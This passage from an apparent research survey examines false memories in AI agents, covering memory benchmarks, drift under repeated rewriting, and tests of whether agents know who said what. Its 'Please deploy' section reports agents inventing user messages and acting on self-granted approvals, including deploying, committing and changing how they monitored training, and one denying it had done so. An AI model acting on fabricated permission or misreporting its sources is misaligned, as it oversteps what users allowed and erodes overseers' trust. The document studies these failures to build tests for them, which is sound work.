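The remedy resembles the paired questions proposed for LoCoMo's traps. Evaluations need to report the share of distractors a system stores, which is one minus its resistance, alongside the share of true memories it stores. A system that cannot tell distractors from true memories should store both at about the same rate, however much it writes.

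| System | Set | True memories stored (%) | Distractors stored (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | Medium | 74.1 | 55.1 | +19.0 |
| Mem0 | Medium | 42.9 | 43.2 | −0.3 |
| Supermemory | Medium | 41.5 | 48.2 | −6.7 |
| Memobase | Medium | 14.6 | 19.2 | −4.7 |
| MemOS | Long | 81.9 | 71.2 | +10.8 |
| Mem0 | Long | 3.2 | 12.4 | −9.1 |
| Supermemory | Long | 53.0 | 63.1 | −10.1 |
| Memobase | Long | 6.2 | 14.6 | −8.4 |

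On these figures, only MemOS did better than chance. Mem0 stored distractors nearly four times as readily as facts, despite its figure of 87.65%. The negative numbers may be too harsh. Recall counts only complete matches, so if distractors are counted more loosely, the comparison is biased against every system. Several people who wrote HaluMem also helped to write MemOS, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test.

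Even so, the distractors are the closest HaluMem comes to evidence about which way memory systems confuse the user and the assistant. They show that these systems readily turn an assistant's unconfirmed claim into a fact about the user. HaluMem has no matching test for attributing the user's words to the assistant, so it cannot show whether that happens as often.

The low hallucination rates for updating make the systems look better than they are. Every system's rate was below 2%, but most systems missed more than half of the updates. On the medium set, Mem0 made 25.50% of the updates correctly, got 0.45% wrong and missed 74.02%. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can hardly get an update wrong if it never stored the original memory. They also looked for each updated memory only among the ten entries that a search returned. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object in *MemTrace* that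 this may not reflect what a system does, since an entry that the search misses counts as an omission even if it is in the store.

In the final test, GPT-4o answered questions using 20 retrieved memories. MemOS did best on the medium set, with 67.23% of answers correct and 15.17% hallucinated. Mem0 got 28.11% right on the long set even though its store was nearly empty. This is less surprising given that 828 of the 3,467 questions are about things the user never mentioned.

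### Wrong answers from a sound store

HaluMem's scores depend heavily on what the systems stored, but a model can also misreport the past even when it is given the record. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya ran a system built on the model Qwen3-32B over the 500 LongMemEval questions and sorted memory failures into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. Three annotators labelled all 500 questions and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

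In the omissions, the model reported that it had not found the information. The confabulations occurred even when the model had already loaded text containing the correct answer, and better search could not have prevented those cases. This shows that such cases exist, but the system answered 24.9% of the questions correctly, so it would be a poor guide to how common they are in a good agent.

A newer model fails much less often under similar conditions. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 306 LongMemEval questions with all the necessary evidence supplied, so retrieval could not be at fault. It got 36 wrong. Judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of these it had used the wrong state of something that changes over time, as an agent would if it said an export was working in May when it had worked only in April. These errors made up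 10 of the 14 failures on questions that combine several sessions, but only 2 of the 8 on questions about a single updated fact. The counts are small, and human annotators tended to apply the label less often than the judges.

A model can invent an answer that the history does not contain, even when nothing in the memory store is fabricated. *MemGuard* (2026) has labels for such answers. In its example, someone asks for the user's blood type, and the search returns two true entries: the user exercises regularly and had a health check last year. The model replies "O+". *MemGuard* calls this false-positive retrieval, because the model treated entries on a related topic as evidence. A second label, context overextension, covers cases where the entries are relevant to the question but do not settle it, and the model fills in the rest. An examiner who saw only the answer "O+" would probably look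 for a false entry about blood types that does not exist.

### Working back from a single failure

HaluMem requires a list of correct memories for every session, but the operator of a working agent has no such list and usually starts from one bad answer. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trace a bad answer back to the faulty step, which they define as one where the fact needed for the answer was in the input but missing from the output. They test a step by replacing its output with a correct one and checking whether the final answer becomes correct.

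They applied this to 467 failures of a small model (4 billion parameters) in conversations that included pictures, and traced 394 of them. Retrieval accounted for 34%, writing for 18%, updating for 10% and answering for the remaining 38%. These shares are specific to that model and benchmark, and a text-only agent with a better model will have different ones. In one case, the answer matched the memory store but was still wrong, because the memory writer had labelled a picture of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user asked for photos of frangipani, the agent returned the wallflower and cited the entry.

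Jiang and colleagues also planted errors. For each one, they ran the conversation a second time as a control, with a harmless edit that only reordered sentences. The planted errors were followed by 267 wrong answers. Restoring the altered fact corrected 209 of these, while 55 were chance changes or also occurred with the harmless edit, and 3 stayed wrong. The control was needed because blaming the planted error for every new mistake would have been wrong about a fifth of the time.

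Deng and colleagues record more detail. They add tracing code to a memory system so that every run produces a graph. Its nodes are pieces of information (a message, a stored entry, a prompt) and operations on them (extracting, updating, searching). Its links show what went into each operation and what came out. An average graph has over 2,200 nodes. They search this graph for the "earliest decisive faulty operation". An operation qualifies if it went wrong although everything upstream of it was correct, and if correcting its output would lead to the right answer provided that every later step worked perfectly. The proviso is needed because several steps can fail in one run. If the memory writer drops Maya's condition and the search later misses the entry anyway, the decisive faulty operation is the write. Deng and colleagues use the perfect run only as a definition and don't carry it out,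 since replaying months of sessions for each suspected operation would be impractical.

They ran four systems (a plain long context, a search over the raw conversation, Mem0 and EverMemOS) on questions from LoCoMo, LongMemEval and a third benchmark, RealMem. Three annotators independently reviewed each system's failures until they had 40 that the system had caused, or 160 in all. They discarded another 67 cases because the benchmark's answer or evidence was faulty, and 3 because the automatic judge was wrong. The memory system therefore did not cause about three in ten of the 230 failures, so it is worth checking that an error is real before looking for its source.

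The automatic tracer starts from the messages most likely to contain the needed fact and follows the information forward. With GPT-5.4, it identified the right type of error in 54.38% of the 160 cases and the exact operation in 38.13%. A variant that searches the operations by keyword found the exact operation more often, in 46.25% of cases. When the same model read the log as one long text, it found the operation in only 18.75%. Supplying the source messages and a description of the system raised the tracer's accuracy to 58.33% on the three systems other than the long context. The tracer is accurate enough to sort many failures roughly, but a person still has to confirm any single diagnosis.

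The tracer found one fault directly relevant to false memories. Mem0 sometimes gave an entry a new date during an update but left its wording alone. That could move Maya's April approval to May while the text stayed accurate, and only comparing the entry's successive versions, including their dates, would reveal the error. But the method traces facts that were lost or altered, and Deng and colleagues excluded questions that the history cannot answer, so it was not designed to explain an answer like "O+".

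### Following a planted error forward

A falsehood can reach an agent's later answers by two routes. The agent may store it and read it back, or the user may repeat it. For example, if the agent wrongly says that the deletion went ahead, Maya may ask how much space it freed, and her question now contains the error. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these routes experimentally in *When Errors Become Memories*.

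They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns each. At the third turn they gave the agent either a correct reply or one with a single false statement, and followed the next 12 turns. Each conversation ran in four versions: no error, the error in memory only, the error in the conversation only, and the error in both. Let *Y* be the share of conversations in which the error turns up at a given distance. The effect of the memory route is then

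*Y*(error in memory only) − *Y*(no error)

and the effect of the question route is the same difference with the error in the conversation only. The agents were two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct, and a larger Qwen model played the user.

When the error was in both places, Qwen's ordinary replies at the next turn repeated it 58 percentage points more often than in the clean version, and OLMo's repeated it 64 points more often. Twelve turns after the injection, these differences had shrunk to 4 and 7 points. Direct questions about the altered fact produced larger differences at the next turn, 94 points for Qwen and 77 for OLMo, and the effect also lasted longer on this measure than in ordinary replies. If an agent stops repeating an error, that is therefore only weak evidence that it has lost the error.

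The memory route generally had the stronger and longer-lasting effect. Xiao and colleagues confirmed this by repairing one Qwen agent three turns after the injection. Cleaning only the conversation reduced the remaining effect by 27.5%, cleaning only the memory by 70.2%, and cleaning both by 98.3%. The researchers kept only conversations in which the error had entered the memory store, but 125 of the 144 qualified for Qwen and 120 for OLMo, so a false reply usually became a false memory. The question route may be weaker or stronger with real people. Maya, for example, would probably notice if the agent claimed she had approved something.

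Whether the error lasted also depended on the type of memory store. It gradually faded from a store that the model rewrote after every turn, but stayed in one that kept each exchange as a separate entry. On this evidence alone, frequent rewriting seems beneficial.

### What repeated rewriting does

Rewriting also erodes true details and can replace them with false ones. One of Liu and Zhao's entries concerns Sharon Brown, a user in HaluMem. In the conversation, she hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. The entry merges these two unrelated facts and describes her as actively building the academy with her network's support. Another entry describes a man as having already carried out car body modifications that he is only learning about.

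Of the 391 entries that Liu and Zhao could decide, 78 (20%) lacked support in the history. Their published examples include two plans recorded as actions and no actions recorded as plans. Liu and Zhao chose these examples to illustrate kinds of error, so someone would have to count how often each mistake occurs among all 78. If the same imbalance held there, it would matter a great deal for whether such errors tend to run in one direction.

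These were single entries as the writer first produced them. Liu and Zhao then followed entries through repeated rounds of extraction and consolidation, and recorded drift in when something happened and in whether it was planned, uncertain or done.

| Model | Drift | At extraction | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Time | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Planned, uncertain or done | 15.8% | 78.1% |
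| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Time | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Planned, uncertain or done | 12.0% | 92.6% |

The rise is steep, but rewriting may not be the only cause, because the set of entries, the writer's settings and the number of cited passages also changed between rounds. The rates combine changes in both directions, so an entry that lost a "probably" counts the same as one that gained it.

A distorted memory makes a model much more likely to fail a question that depends on it. Liu and Zhao gave a model the correct memory, a distorted one or none, and kept the rest of its context the same. Compared with the correct memory, the distorted one raised the failure rate by 93.0 percentage points for Gemma, 83.8 for Qwen and 92.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. Removing the memory raised the failure rate by 92.8 to 99.5 points on questions that only that memory could answer. These results are close to the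 worst case, because the questions were designed to depend on the altered or missing detail. They show that the models almost always used the memory they were given, even when it was distorted.

The models also did not reliably catch unsupported entries before storage. Even with the wider history supplied, the three models accepted between 59% and 90% of the 78 unsupported entries. In a separate test with constructed entries, Qwen accepted between 65% and 88% of false combinations when the history contained the plausible pieces, and at most 10% when irrelevant text of the same length replaced them. Merged memories are easy to write and hard for a checking model to catch because all their parts are in the history. An examiner who uses a model as the judge in step 2 should first test it on known mergers.

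Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, isolated rewriting more cleanly. They studied lessons that agents draw from past tasks, such as "if the pattern is symmetrical, try reflecting it", where Liu and Zhao studied records of events. GPT-5.4 first solved 19 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI family without any memory. It then built up a memory from those same puzzles and their correct solutions, rewriting its notes after each one. After ten rounds it solved only 52.6% of them, or 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it went on solving every one, even after 50 rounds. Both versions had the same correct material, so the damage came from the way the model updated its notes. (The paper's abstract has GPT-5.4 failing on 54% of the puzzles, but in the results 54% is roughly the share it still solved.)

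Stronger models also decline. Zhang and colleagues let four of them manage their own notes freely over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the test puzzles without memory, peaked at 80% with memory and ended at 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 also declined from its peak but ended at 48%, above its starting point of 40%. Picking out the peak afterwards somewhat exaggerates the fall, since part of any peak is luck.

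These results measure whether notes are useful, and a note can become useless without becoming false. But Zhang and colleagues also examined the steps of the updating process separately, and what they found applies to records of events as well. They had GPT-5.4 process the same puzzles in the same order and restricted what it could do to its notes.

| What the model could do | Puzzles solved (%) |
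|---|---|
| Rewrite old notes and add new ones | 43.2 |
| Add notes only, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Add notes only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the original records, with no notes | 76.6 |

Zhang and colleagues describe editing old notes as the most damaging single step, but their figures suggest that having the old notes in view did more harm. Forbidding edits and deletions while the old notes stayed in view gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old notes then gained another 20. The experiment doesn't show whether the model wrote worse notes with the old ones in view because it leaned toward them or because they distracted it, but a model that rereads its own notes at every session could make new entries agree with an earlier version of events.

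## Testing whether an agent knows who said what

If an agent wrongly tells Maya that she approved a deletion, saved copies of its memory store can show which step failed, but not whether the agent habitually credits its own words to her. Testing for that requires many statements of known origin and questions that don't reveal the origin, such as "Who first suggested deleting the backups?"

### The procedure

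1. Build a history in which the user makes some statements, tools return others, and the agent produces the rest. Record the source of each one as it appears.
2. Put a delay between the statements and the test, such as unrelated turns, the end of the session or several rounds of consolidation.
3. Show the agent each statement without its source and make it choose between "user", "tool" and "agent", shuffling the order of the options.
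4. Count the answers in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true source and a column for each answer.

The agent must have produced the statements that count as its own. If the examiner writes a sentence and inserts it into the history under the agent's name, the test instead measures whether the agent accepts a false label, as choice blindness experiments do.

Here is an invented result for 100 statements from each source.

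| True source | Answered "user" | Answered "tool" | Answered "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Tool | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Agent | 50 | 20 | 30 |

This agent gets 180 of the 300 right, or 60%. An agent with 60 right answers in every row and 20 errors in each of the other cells would also score 60%, but its errors would not favor any source. The agent in the table takes half of its own statements for the user's and almost never does the reverse. Its 90% on the user's statements overstates how well it remembers what users say, because it answered "user" 170 times and was right in only 90 of those cases. When this agent says "you told me that", an operator should expect it to be right about half the time. Accuracy is even less informative when the mix of sources is uneven. If the user had made 80% of the statements, an agent that always answered "user" would score 80%.

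With two sources, signal detection theory separates the ability to tell them apart from a preference for one answer. The theory assumes that each remembered item gives the agent some amount of evidence that it came from outside. Outside items give more evidence on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the agent answers "outside" whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Let *H* be the share of outside items that the agent calls outside, and *F* the share of its own items that it calls outside. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

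sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, and it is zero if the agent cannot tell the sources apart. The criterion is the position of the threshold. It is zero if the agent has no preference and negative if it answers "outside" too readily.

### Supplied words and invented words

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) ran this kind of test on six open models: four versions of Gemma 3 (two with 12 billion parameters and two with 27 billion), Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. They used word pairs like those Garrison and colleagues used with people. For each pair, the model had to either copy the second word or, if it was left blank, fill in a word of its own. It then had to label the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rate its confidence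 from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, the question about the source came almost immediately, either in the same message as the pair or two turns later. All six models recognised their own words every time, but this is a weak test of memory because the blank was still in the recent text. In every mistake, a model claimed a supplied word as its own. The smallest Gemma recognised only 47.9% of the supplied words when the tasks came in separate turns.

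Some of these mistakes arose because the model had miscopied the word before it was asked about the source. When all the tasks came in one message, the same Gemma replaced 63.2% of the supplied words with others. If a model reads "thread" and writes "needle", "internal" is arguably the right answer about "needle", though the scorer marks it wrong. An examiner therefore has to check that the agent repeated the item correctly before counting a source error. Miscopying doesn't explain all the mistakes, because when the tasks came in separate turns, that Gemma miscopied only 10.4% of the words but still recognised only 53.5% of those it had copied correctly.

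The second experiment asked the source questions only after all the pairs. Each run had 10 or 20 pairs, half of them supplied, and the model then saw only the first word of each pair. Ranjan and colleagues ran each model 200 times in each condition. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76.34% of the supplied words but only 38.46% of their own, and credited the rest of their own words to someone else.

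After a delay, the usual error was to credit the agent's words to someone else. Garrison and colleagues found the same bias in people. In HaluMem, memory systems also erred in this direction, storing an assistant's unconfirmed claims as facts about the user. But the immediate test showed the opposite bias, so the direction can't be assumed to be a fixed property of these models.

Two features of the task affect how far the result extends to agents. First, the conversation continued without a break, so the earlier messages, with their blanks and supplied words, should still have been in the context window. If they were, the models failed to use text that was available to them. Ranjan and colleagues left the window length at the software's default, so anyone repeating the test should confirm that the first pairs had not dropped out of it. Second, the model wrote the second word in its own reply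 whether it was copying or inventing it, so to answer correctly it had to check the message before that reply. Agents face the same difficulty whenever they restate what a user has told them.

The order of the two options made no measurable difference. Their wording may have mattered more, because "internal" was defined as a word "imagined by you", and a model might avoid saying that it imagined anything. Repeating the test with plainer options, such as "I chose this word" and "the user gave me this word", would show how much of the lean away from "internal" comes from the wording.

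### What the pooled figures hide

The two percentages can illustrate the signal detection measures. Treating supplied words as the outside items, *H* = 0.7634 and *F* = 0.6154, so

*d*′ = 0.717 − 0.293 = 0.42

*c* = −½(0.717 + 0.293), or about −0.50

On these numbers, the models could barely tell the sources apart and were clearly biased toward answering "supplied". With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have been right about 58% of the time on both kinds of word. Ranjan and colleagues define *H* and *F* by the answer "internal", so their criterion has the opposite sign, +0.50.

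This calculation is only illustrative because it treats six different models as one. Ranjan and colleagues warn against pooling and calculate the measures for each run separately. By their method, most models had a sensitivity near zero without feedback, but Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.01 in the runs with 10 pairs and 1.62 in those with 20. If the other five models had scored zero, the average for all six would have been about 0.3, close to the pooled figure, even though no model would have scored near it.

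Llama's score is better than it looks. A run with 10 pairs has only five words of each kind, and the standard correction, which keeps *z* from becoming infinite when a model gets everything right, limits a perfect run to 2.77. Llama could therefore mostly tell its own words from supplied ones, while most of the other models were guessing, usually with a bias in the same direction. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma trained to run at reduced numerical precision is an extreme case. Without feedback, it labelled all its own words as supplied in 376 of 400 runs and got them all right in the other 24.

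In half of the runs, the models received feedback after each answer on whether it was right. On average, this removed the lean, and the models correctly attributed 56.50% of supplied words and 56.68% of their own. Results again varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 improved to a sensitivity of 2.28 in the shorter runs, while the smallest Gemma fell to −0.95, meaning it systematically swapped the two answers. A negative score requires some ability to tell the sources apart, since guessing would give a score of about zero. Feedback also made the models miscopy more of the supplied words.

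Asking a model how sure it is does not help tell right answers from wrong ones either. Across all runs, average confidence differed by only 0.001 points between the two. When Llama 3.3 received feedback in the shorter runs, its more confident answers were more often wrong than its less confident ones.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best current agents are far more capable. The percentages are a poor guide to how often those agents make the same mistake, but the method can still be used to test them.

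### "Please deploy"

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made the same error in real work. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking it for the five worst errors in a draft article. It listed five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer questioned this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

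In Dwyer's second case, Claude failed to find some of the cheap flights it was looking for and asked whether to try again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, thanking Claude for the work so far and promising to check the missing routes by hand.

Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), includes similar cases reported by other people. In one, Claude wrote an instruction to tear down an H100, an expensive AI processor, and then attributed the instruction to the user. In another, Claude asked whether it should commit its progress, which means saving changes to the project's history, and treated its own question as approval. A LessWrong post, *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, describes agents that repeatedly checked on the training of other models. Between checks, the agents wrote messages labelled as a human's, some of which contained instructions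 to change how they monitored the training, and then followed those instructions.

These cases contain two separate errors. The agent first invents an event by writing a message in the user's voice, and later misattributes the message by reporting that the user sent it. An examiner who saw only the later report could not tell the two errors apart.

Many of these invented messages gave the agent permission, but that doesn't show that agents tend to invent messages that suit them. Dwyer points out that people may notice the fault only when the agent has given itself permission to do something bad. An invented message that changed nothing would probably go unnoticed. The flight search is a partial exception, because the invented message told the agent to stop, although stopping also let it abandon a task at which it had just failed. A collection of complaints can't show how often agents invent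 user messages, or how often those messages suit the agent. Finding out would require searching a random sample of complete transcripts for user messages that no user sent.

### A fault in the software or in the model?

Claude Code consists of a model and a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and displays its replies. One explanation is that the harness labels some of the model's output as the user's, and the model accurately reports the wrong label it was given. The rival explanation is that the labels are right, but the model writes the user's next message itself and then ignores the label marking that text as its own.

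Dwyer at first blamed the harness, partly because Claude was so sure that the user had sent the message. Claude's certainty is weak evidence, because confidence had little to do with accuracy in the word-pair experiment. Dwyer became less certain after people reported the same behaviour in other products and models, including on ChatGPT's website, and it seemed to happen more as a conversation approached the limit of the context window. A labelling bug in Claude Code could not cause errors on ChatGPT, though each product might have its own bug.

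A commenter on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* explains how a model could produce user messages itself. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, including both sides of a conversation. Special markers around each message then keep a chat model writing only the assistant's side. If the model fails to process those markers correctly, the most natural continuation of "Shall I commit this?" is a reply from the user.

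The clearest evidence comes from another program running a Claude model, the code editor Cursor. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user reports that Claude Opus 4.7 offered several options and then acted on a message choosing option B, though the user had sent no such message. Cursor's staff confirmed faults in both the harness and the model. The harness was adding a request to continue after replies that were already complete, and the model was repeating the tags that Cursor puts around a user's messages, so its own output looked like a message from the user. The staff later said that the harness fault had become much less common and that they were still tracking the model fault.

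Anthropic blamed three faults in Claude Code's harness, rather than the models, for weeks of poor performance that spring (summarised in Willison, 2026). One fault came from a change on 26 March that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but kept clearing it on every later turn. Anthropic wrote that Claude carried on "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". This could well make an agent worse at recognising its own decisions, but it cannot explain Dwyer's first two cases, which happened in January.

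The raw input that the harness sent to the model would show whether the harness or the model caused a particular misattribution. If the invented message appears there under the user's label, the harness put it there. If it appears under the assistant's label and the agent still says that the user wrote it, the error came from the model. To separate these causes, testers should run an attribution test twice, once through the finished product and once on the model alone with labels known to be correct.

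According to undated release notes for Claude Code, Anthropic changed the notifications about background tasks to state that no human input has occurred, so that the agent would stop acting on fabricated approvals in the transcript. This suggests that Anthropic found that the model had made up some of the approvals, because a labelling bug would call for a correction to the labels. The change only covers background tasks, and the notes give no figures for how often the agent had acted on such approvals or how well the change worked.

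At least one of the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models tracks a wider category. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an automated audit looked for "input hallucination" among other failures of honesty. An input can be a file or a tool result as well as a user's message, so a rate for the whole category would not show how often a model invents a message from the user. An audit of invention would also miss the later step, in which the model misremembers who wrote the message.

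An agent's own account of who said what cannot replace a test. In a case from the end of March reported on LessWrong, the user told Claude Opus 4.6, "I didn't type that." Claude agreed that the message was not the user's and ignored it. It did not say that it had written the message itself, and it may have agreed only because the user had just said so. Dwyer asked Claude whether it had done this, and Claude denied it. An examiner should therefore ask every source question in the same neutral words.

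### When two models share a memory

Agents usually exchange text, which can include the sender's name. Some experimental systems instead let one model read another's key-value cache, the internal values a model stores for text it has processed. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) tested whether the receiving model can still tell its own assignment from its partner's.

Xu gave two copies of one model, a receiver and a partner, private cards about choosing a delivery service. The cards gave different priorities, such as fastest delivery on one and highest reliability on the other, and only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let the receiver read the partner's cache and asked it about the surcharge to test whether the information had arrived. Xu also asked which priority the receiver had been assigned at the start, to test whether it had kept the partner's information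 separate from its own.

Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the right surcharge every time, but gave the partner's priority as their own in 49.3% and 49.1% of answers. Across the 600 versions of the task, each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to the partner, so a model that ignored ownership would make this mistake about half the time. When Xu made the partner's cache count double, the rates rose to 95.8% and 85.1%. The partner's name was in the cache throughout, and even a card written entirely in the third person ("Participant Lambda was assigned...") made almost no difference.

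A text message from the partner had a very different effect. Neither model claimed the partner's priority when the message was signed. When it was unsigned, Llama still never did, and Qwen did in 14.6% of answers. The comparison is not exact, since the message held a short reflection and the cache held the whole card. Still, the result is encouraging for ordinary memory stores, whose text entries can each be signed.

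The cache's position also affected the error rate. The cache had originally occupied the same positions in the sequence as the receiver's own text. When Xu moved it to just before that text without changing a word, Qwen's error rate fell from 49.3% to 5.0%, but Llama's fell only to 43.4%. Xu's other questions show that Qwen had not become better at attribution. When asked which priority the partner had, the receiver named the correct one less often than before, and more often named that of a bystander called Robin. Moving the cache had made the partner's priority less prominent whoever the question was about, so a test with questions only about the receiver would have shown a large improvement.

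The receiver also could not accurately report whether another model's memory had entered its own. It answered yes about as often when the inserted cache was a copy of its own memory.

In these errors the model attributes someone else's assignment to itself, which is the opposite of the errors in the delayed word-pair test. At equal weight, though, the receiver chose between priorities by their content and not by whose they were, so the errors don't amount to a preference for the self or for the other. When the two copies exchanged priorities, the priority that had won before tended to win again. This is a reason to rotate content between sources in any attribution test, because otherwise a model that tends to pick one answer can appear to favour one speaker.

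### The missing test for tool results

Hardly anyone has measured source confusions that involve a tool. Ranjan and colleagues list tool outputs among the sources they did not test with their word pairs.

The closest existing test is for robots. *eMEM* (Rasheed and Kabtoul, 2026) presents a memory system that stores what a robot perceives as it moves through simulated houses. The system tags each entry with the component that produced it, such as a model that describes whole scenes or a detector that lists objects. One question in the source monitoring task is whether the robot learned about some bread from the scene description or from the object detector. The system scored 78.6 out of 100 on 70 such questions, with full marks on 71.4% of them.

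A smaller comparison on 22 questions shows that storing a tag is not enough. The full system scored 83.0, but when Rasheed and Kabtoul turned off exact-word matching in its search, the score dropped to 47.7, even though the tags were still in the store. The search then ranked entries by similarity of meaning, and many entries about the same room mean nearly the same thing, so the right one did not reliably come first. Twenty-two questions are too few for a precise estimate, but a drop of 35 points is hard to dismiss. However, the task only compares one instrument with another. It includes no statements from a user or ones the robot came up with itself, so it cannot show whether an agent mistakes its own guess for a measurement.

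therealjhuber describes a case of this mistake in *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*. Claude reported finding a hidden malicious instruction in some output files and asked how to proceed. The user chose to have it investigated, then asked whether the instruction was real. Claude searched the files, found nothing, and said that it had invented the whole thing. Searching two files was enough to expose this error, but a false memory of a tool result from three weeks earlier would be harder to check if nobody had kept the output.

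A proper test would need the same statement to come from each source in turn. In the word-pair study, the models rated their own words as more closely related to the first word than the words supplied to them, by 12.8 points out of 100, so the source could be partly guessed from the content. A test can avoid this by taking something the agent really said and reusing it as a statement from the other sources.

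Suppose that in the first history, Maya asks why the export failed and the agent guesses that old backups have filled the disk. In the second, Maya says this herself, in the agent's exact words. In the third, those words appear in the output of a diagnostic tool. The three histories should otherwise match as closely as possible, and the agent should not restate the claim in the second and third. (A separate set of histories should let it do so, because agents constantly repeat tool output, and the repetition may cause the confusion.) After the delay, the examiner asks who first said that old backups had filled the disk. The options are the user, the tool, the agent and nobody, and some questions concern claims that appear nowhere in the history.

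The examiner should ask these questions under three conditions:

- with the full, labelled transcript in the context window;
- with only the memory store, as the agent wrote it;
- with only the memory store, after adding the true source to each entry.

Errors in the first condition come from the model's reading of the transcript. If errors appear only in the second, the memory writer probably dropped the source or recorded the wrong one, and the entries will show which. An entry such as "old backups had filled the disk" includes no source, so the agent's forced answer shows which source it assumes by default. The examiner should report results for these entries separately, because they are especially useful for testing whether errors favor one source. The third condition shows how many errors remain when the source information is available.

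With three sources, the examiner can measure the lean between any two by comparing the odds within their rows. In the invented matrix at the start, the agent's preference for answering "user" over "agent" is

√[(50 × 90) / (30 × 5)] = √30, or about 5.5

The 50 and 30 are the agent's own statements that it credited to the user and to itself, respectively. The 90 and 5 are the user's statements that it credited to the user and to itself. A value of 1 would mean no lean toward either speaker. The agent with evenly spread errors gets this value: √[(20 × 60) / (60 × 20)] = 1. The formula assumes that the agent's statements resemble the user's as much as the user's resemble the agent's. Using identical sentences makes this assumption reasonable. If a cell is empty, adding 0.5 to every cell keeps the result finite.

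If the answers were independent, about 200 statements per source would give each percentage a margin of error of about 7 points. Answers about the same history are not independent, because an agent that settles on "user" may keep giving that answer, as the Gemma model did in 376 of its 400 runs. It is therefore better to use many short histories than a few long ones, and to calculate the margin of error by resampling whole histories.

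## Testing for merged episodes and for typical details that never happened

An agent can record Maya's April approval in an entry about May. A test of who said what would miss this error because the entry names the right speaker. A test for merged episodes checks whether the agent links each detail to the right event.

### Two similar events and a spare detail

The examiner writes pairs of similar events that differ in a few details. For each detail, the examiner also chooses a third value that would fit either event but occurs in neither. Maya's two failed exports can serve as an example, with some invented details added.

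| Detail | April export | May export | Spare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | A | B | C |
| Cause | Expired password | Full disk | Lost network connection |
| Time of failure | 23:40 | 02:14 | 04:05 |
| Maya's decision | Approved a fix | Wanted to ask Omar first | Cancelled the export |

After a delay, the examiner asks which server the export failed on in May and offers A, B, C and "the record doesn't say". B is correct, and A comes from the April event. C comes from neither event, so an agent that chooses it is guessing or has invented the detail.

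Suppose 200 questions of this kind produce 130 correct answers, 40 values from the other event, 10 spare values and 20 refusals. An agent that had forgotten the detail and guessed would choose the other event's value about as often as the spare one, so about 10 of the 40 are probably guesses. Based on the remaining 30, the estimated rate at which details moved between events is 15%. This estimate assumes that the values are equally attractive, so the examiner should rotate them across histories. The spare value should also appear in an unrelated conversation, because otherwise the agent might prefer the other event's value merely because it has seen it before.

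Testers need to ask several questions about each event and group the answers by event before counting them, because one wrong answer doesn't show whether the agent merged two events or recalled the wrong one. An agent that answers every question about May with April's details has found the wrong episode, perhaps because an entry has the wrong date. If it instead combines details from both events, such as a full disk on server B and Maya's approval of the fix, it has merged them.

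Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, ran a yes-or-no version of such a test on GPT-4.1. The model read a long list of made-up objects and their locations, then had to say whether a given object was in a given location. Half of the questions paired an object with a location from another fact, so both parts were familiar and only the combination was false. Each object and location appeared in between 1 and 20 facts. When they appeared in only one fact, the model recognised 97.0% of the true pairs and wrongly accepted 16.9% of the false ones. When they appeared in 20, it recognised 98.8% of the true pairs but wrongly accepted 52.5% of the false ones. A test with only true pairs would have shown a slight improvement in memory and missed the increase in false memories.

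GPT-4.1 had the whole list in its context window, so its false acceptances were reading errors. They were about as common with two facts as with one, and began to increase at three. A test history with only two failed exports may therefore miss mergers that an agent would make after twenty failures on the same few servers, so some test histories should contain many similar events.

Cao and colleagues asked all 1,960 questions of each run in one continuous conversation, and the model accepted 12.7% of the false pairs in the first stretch but 64.9% in the last. By then its context held hundreds of false pairs from earlier questions, which may have made such combinations look familiar, but the longer context alone could also explain the rise. Asking each question in a fresh copy of the agent avoids the problem.

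### Payments that nobody made

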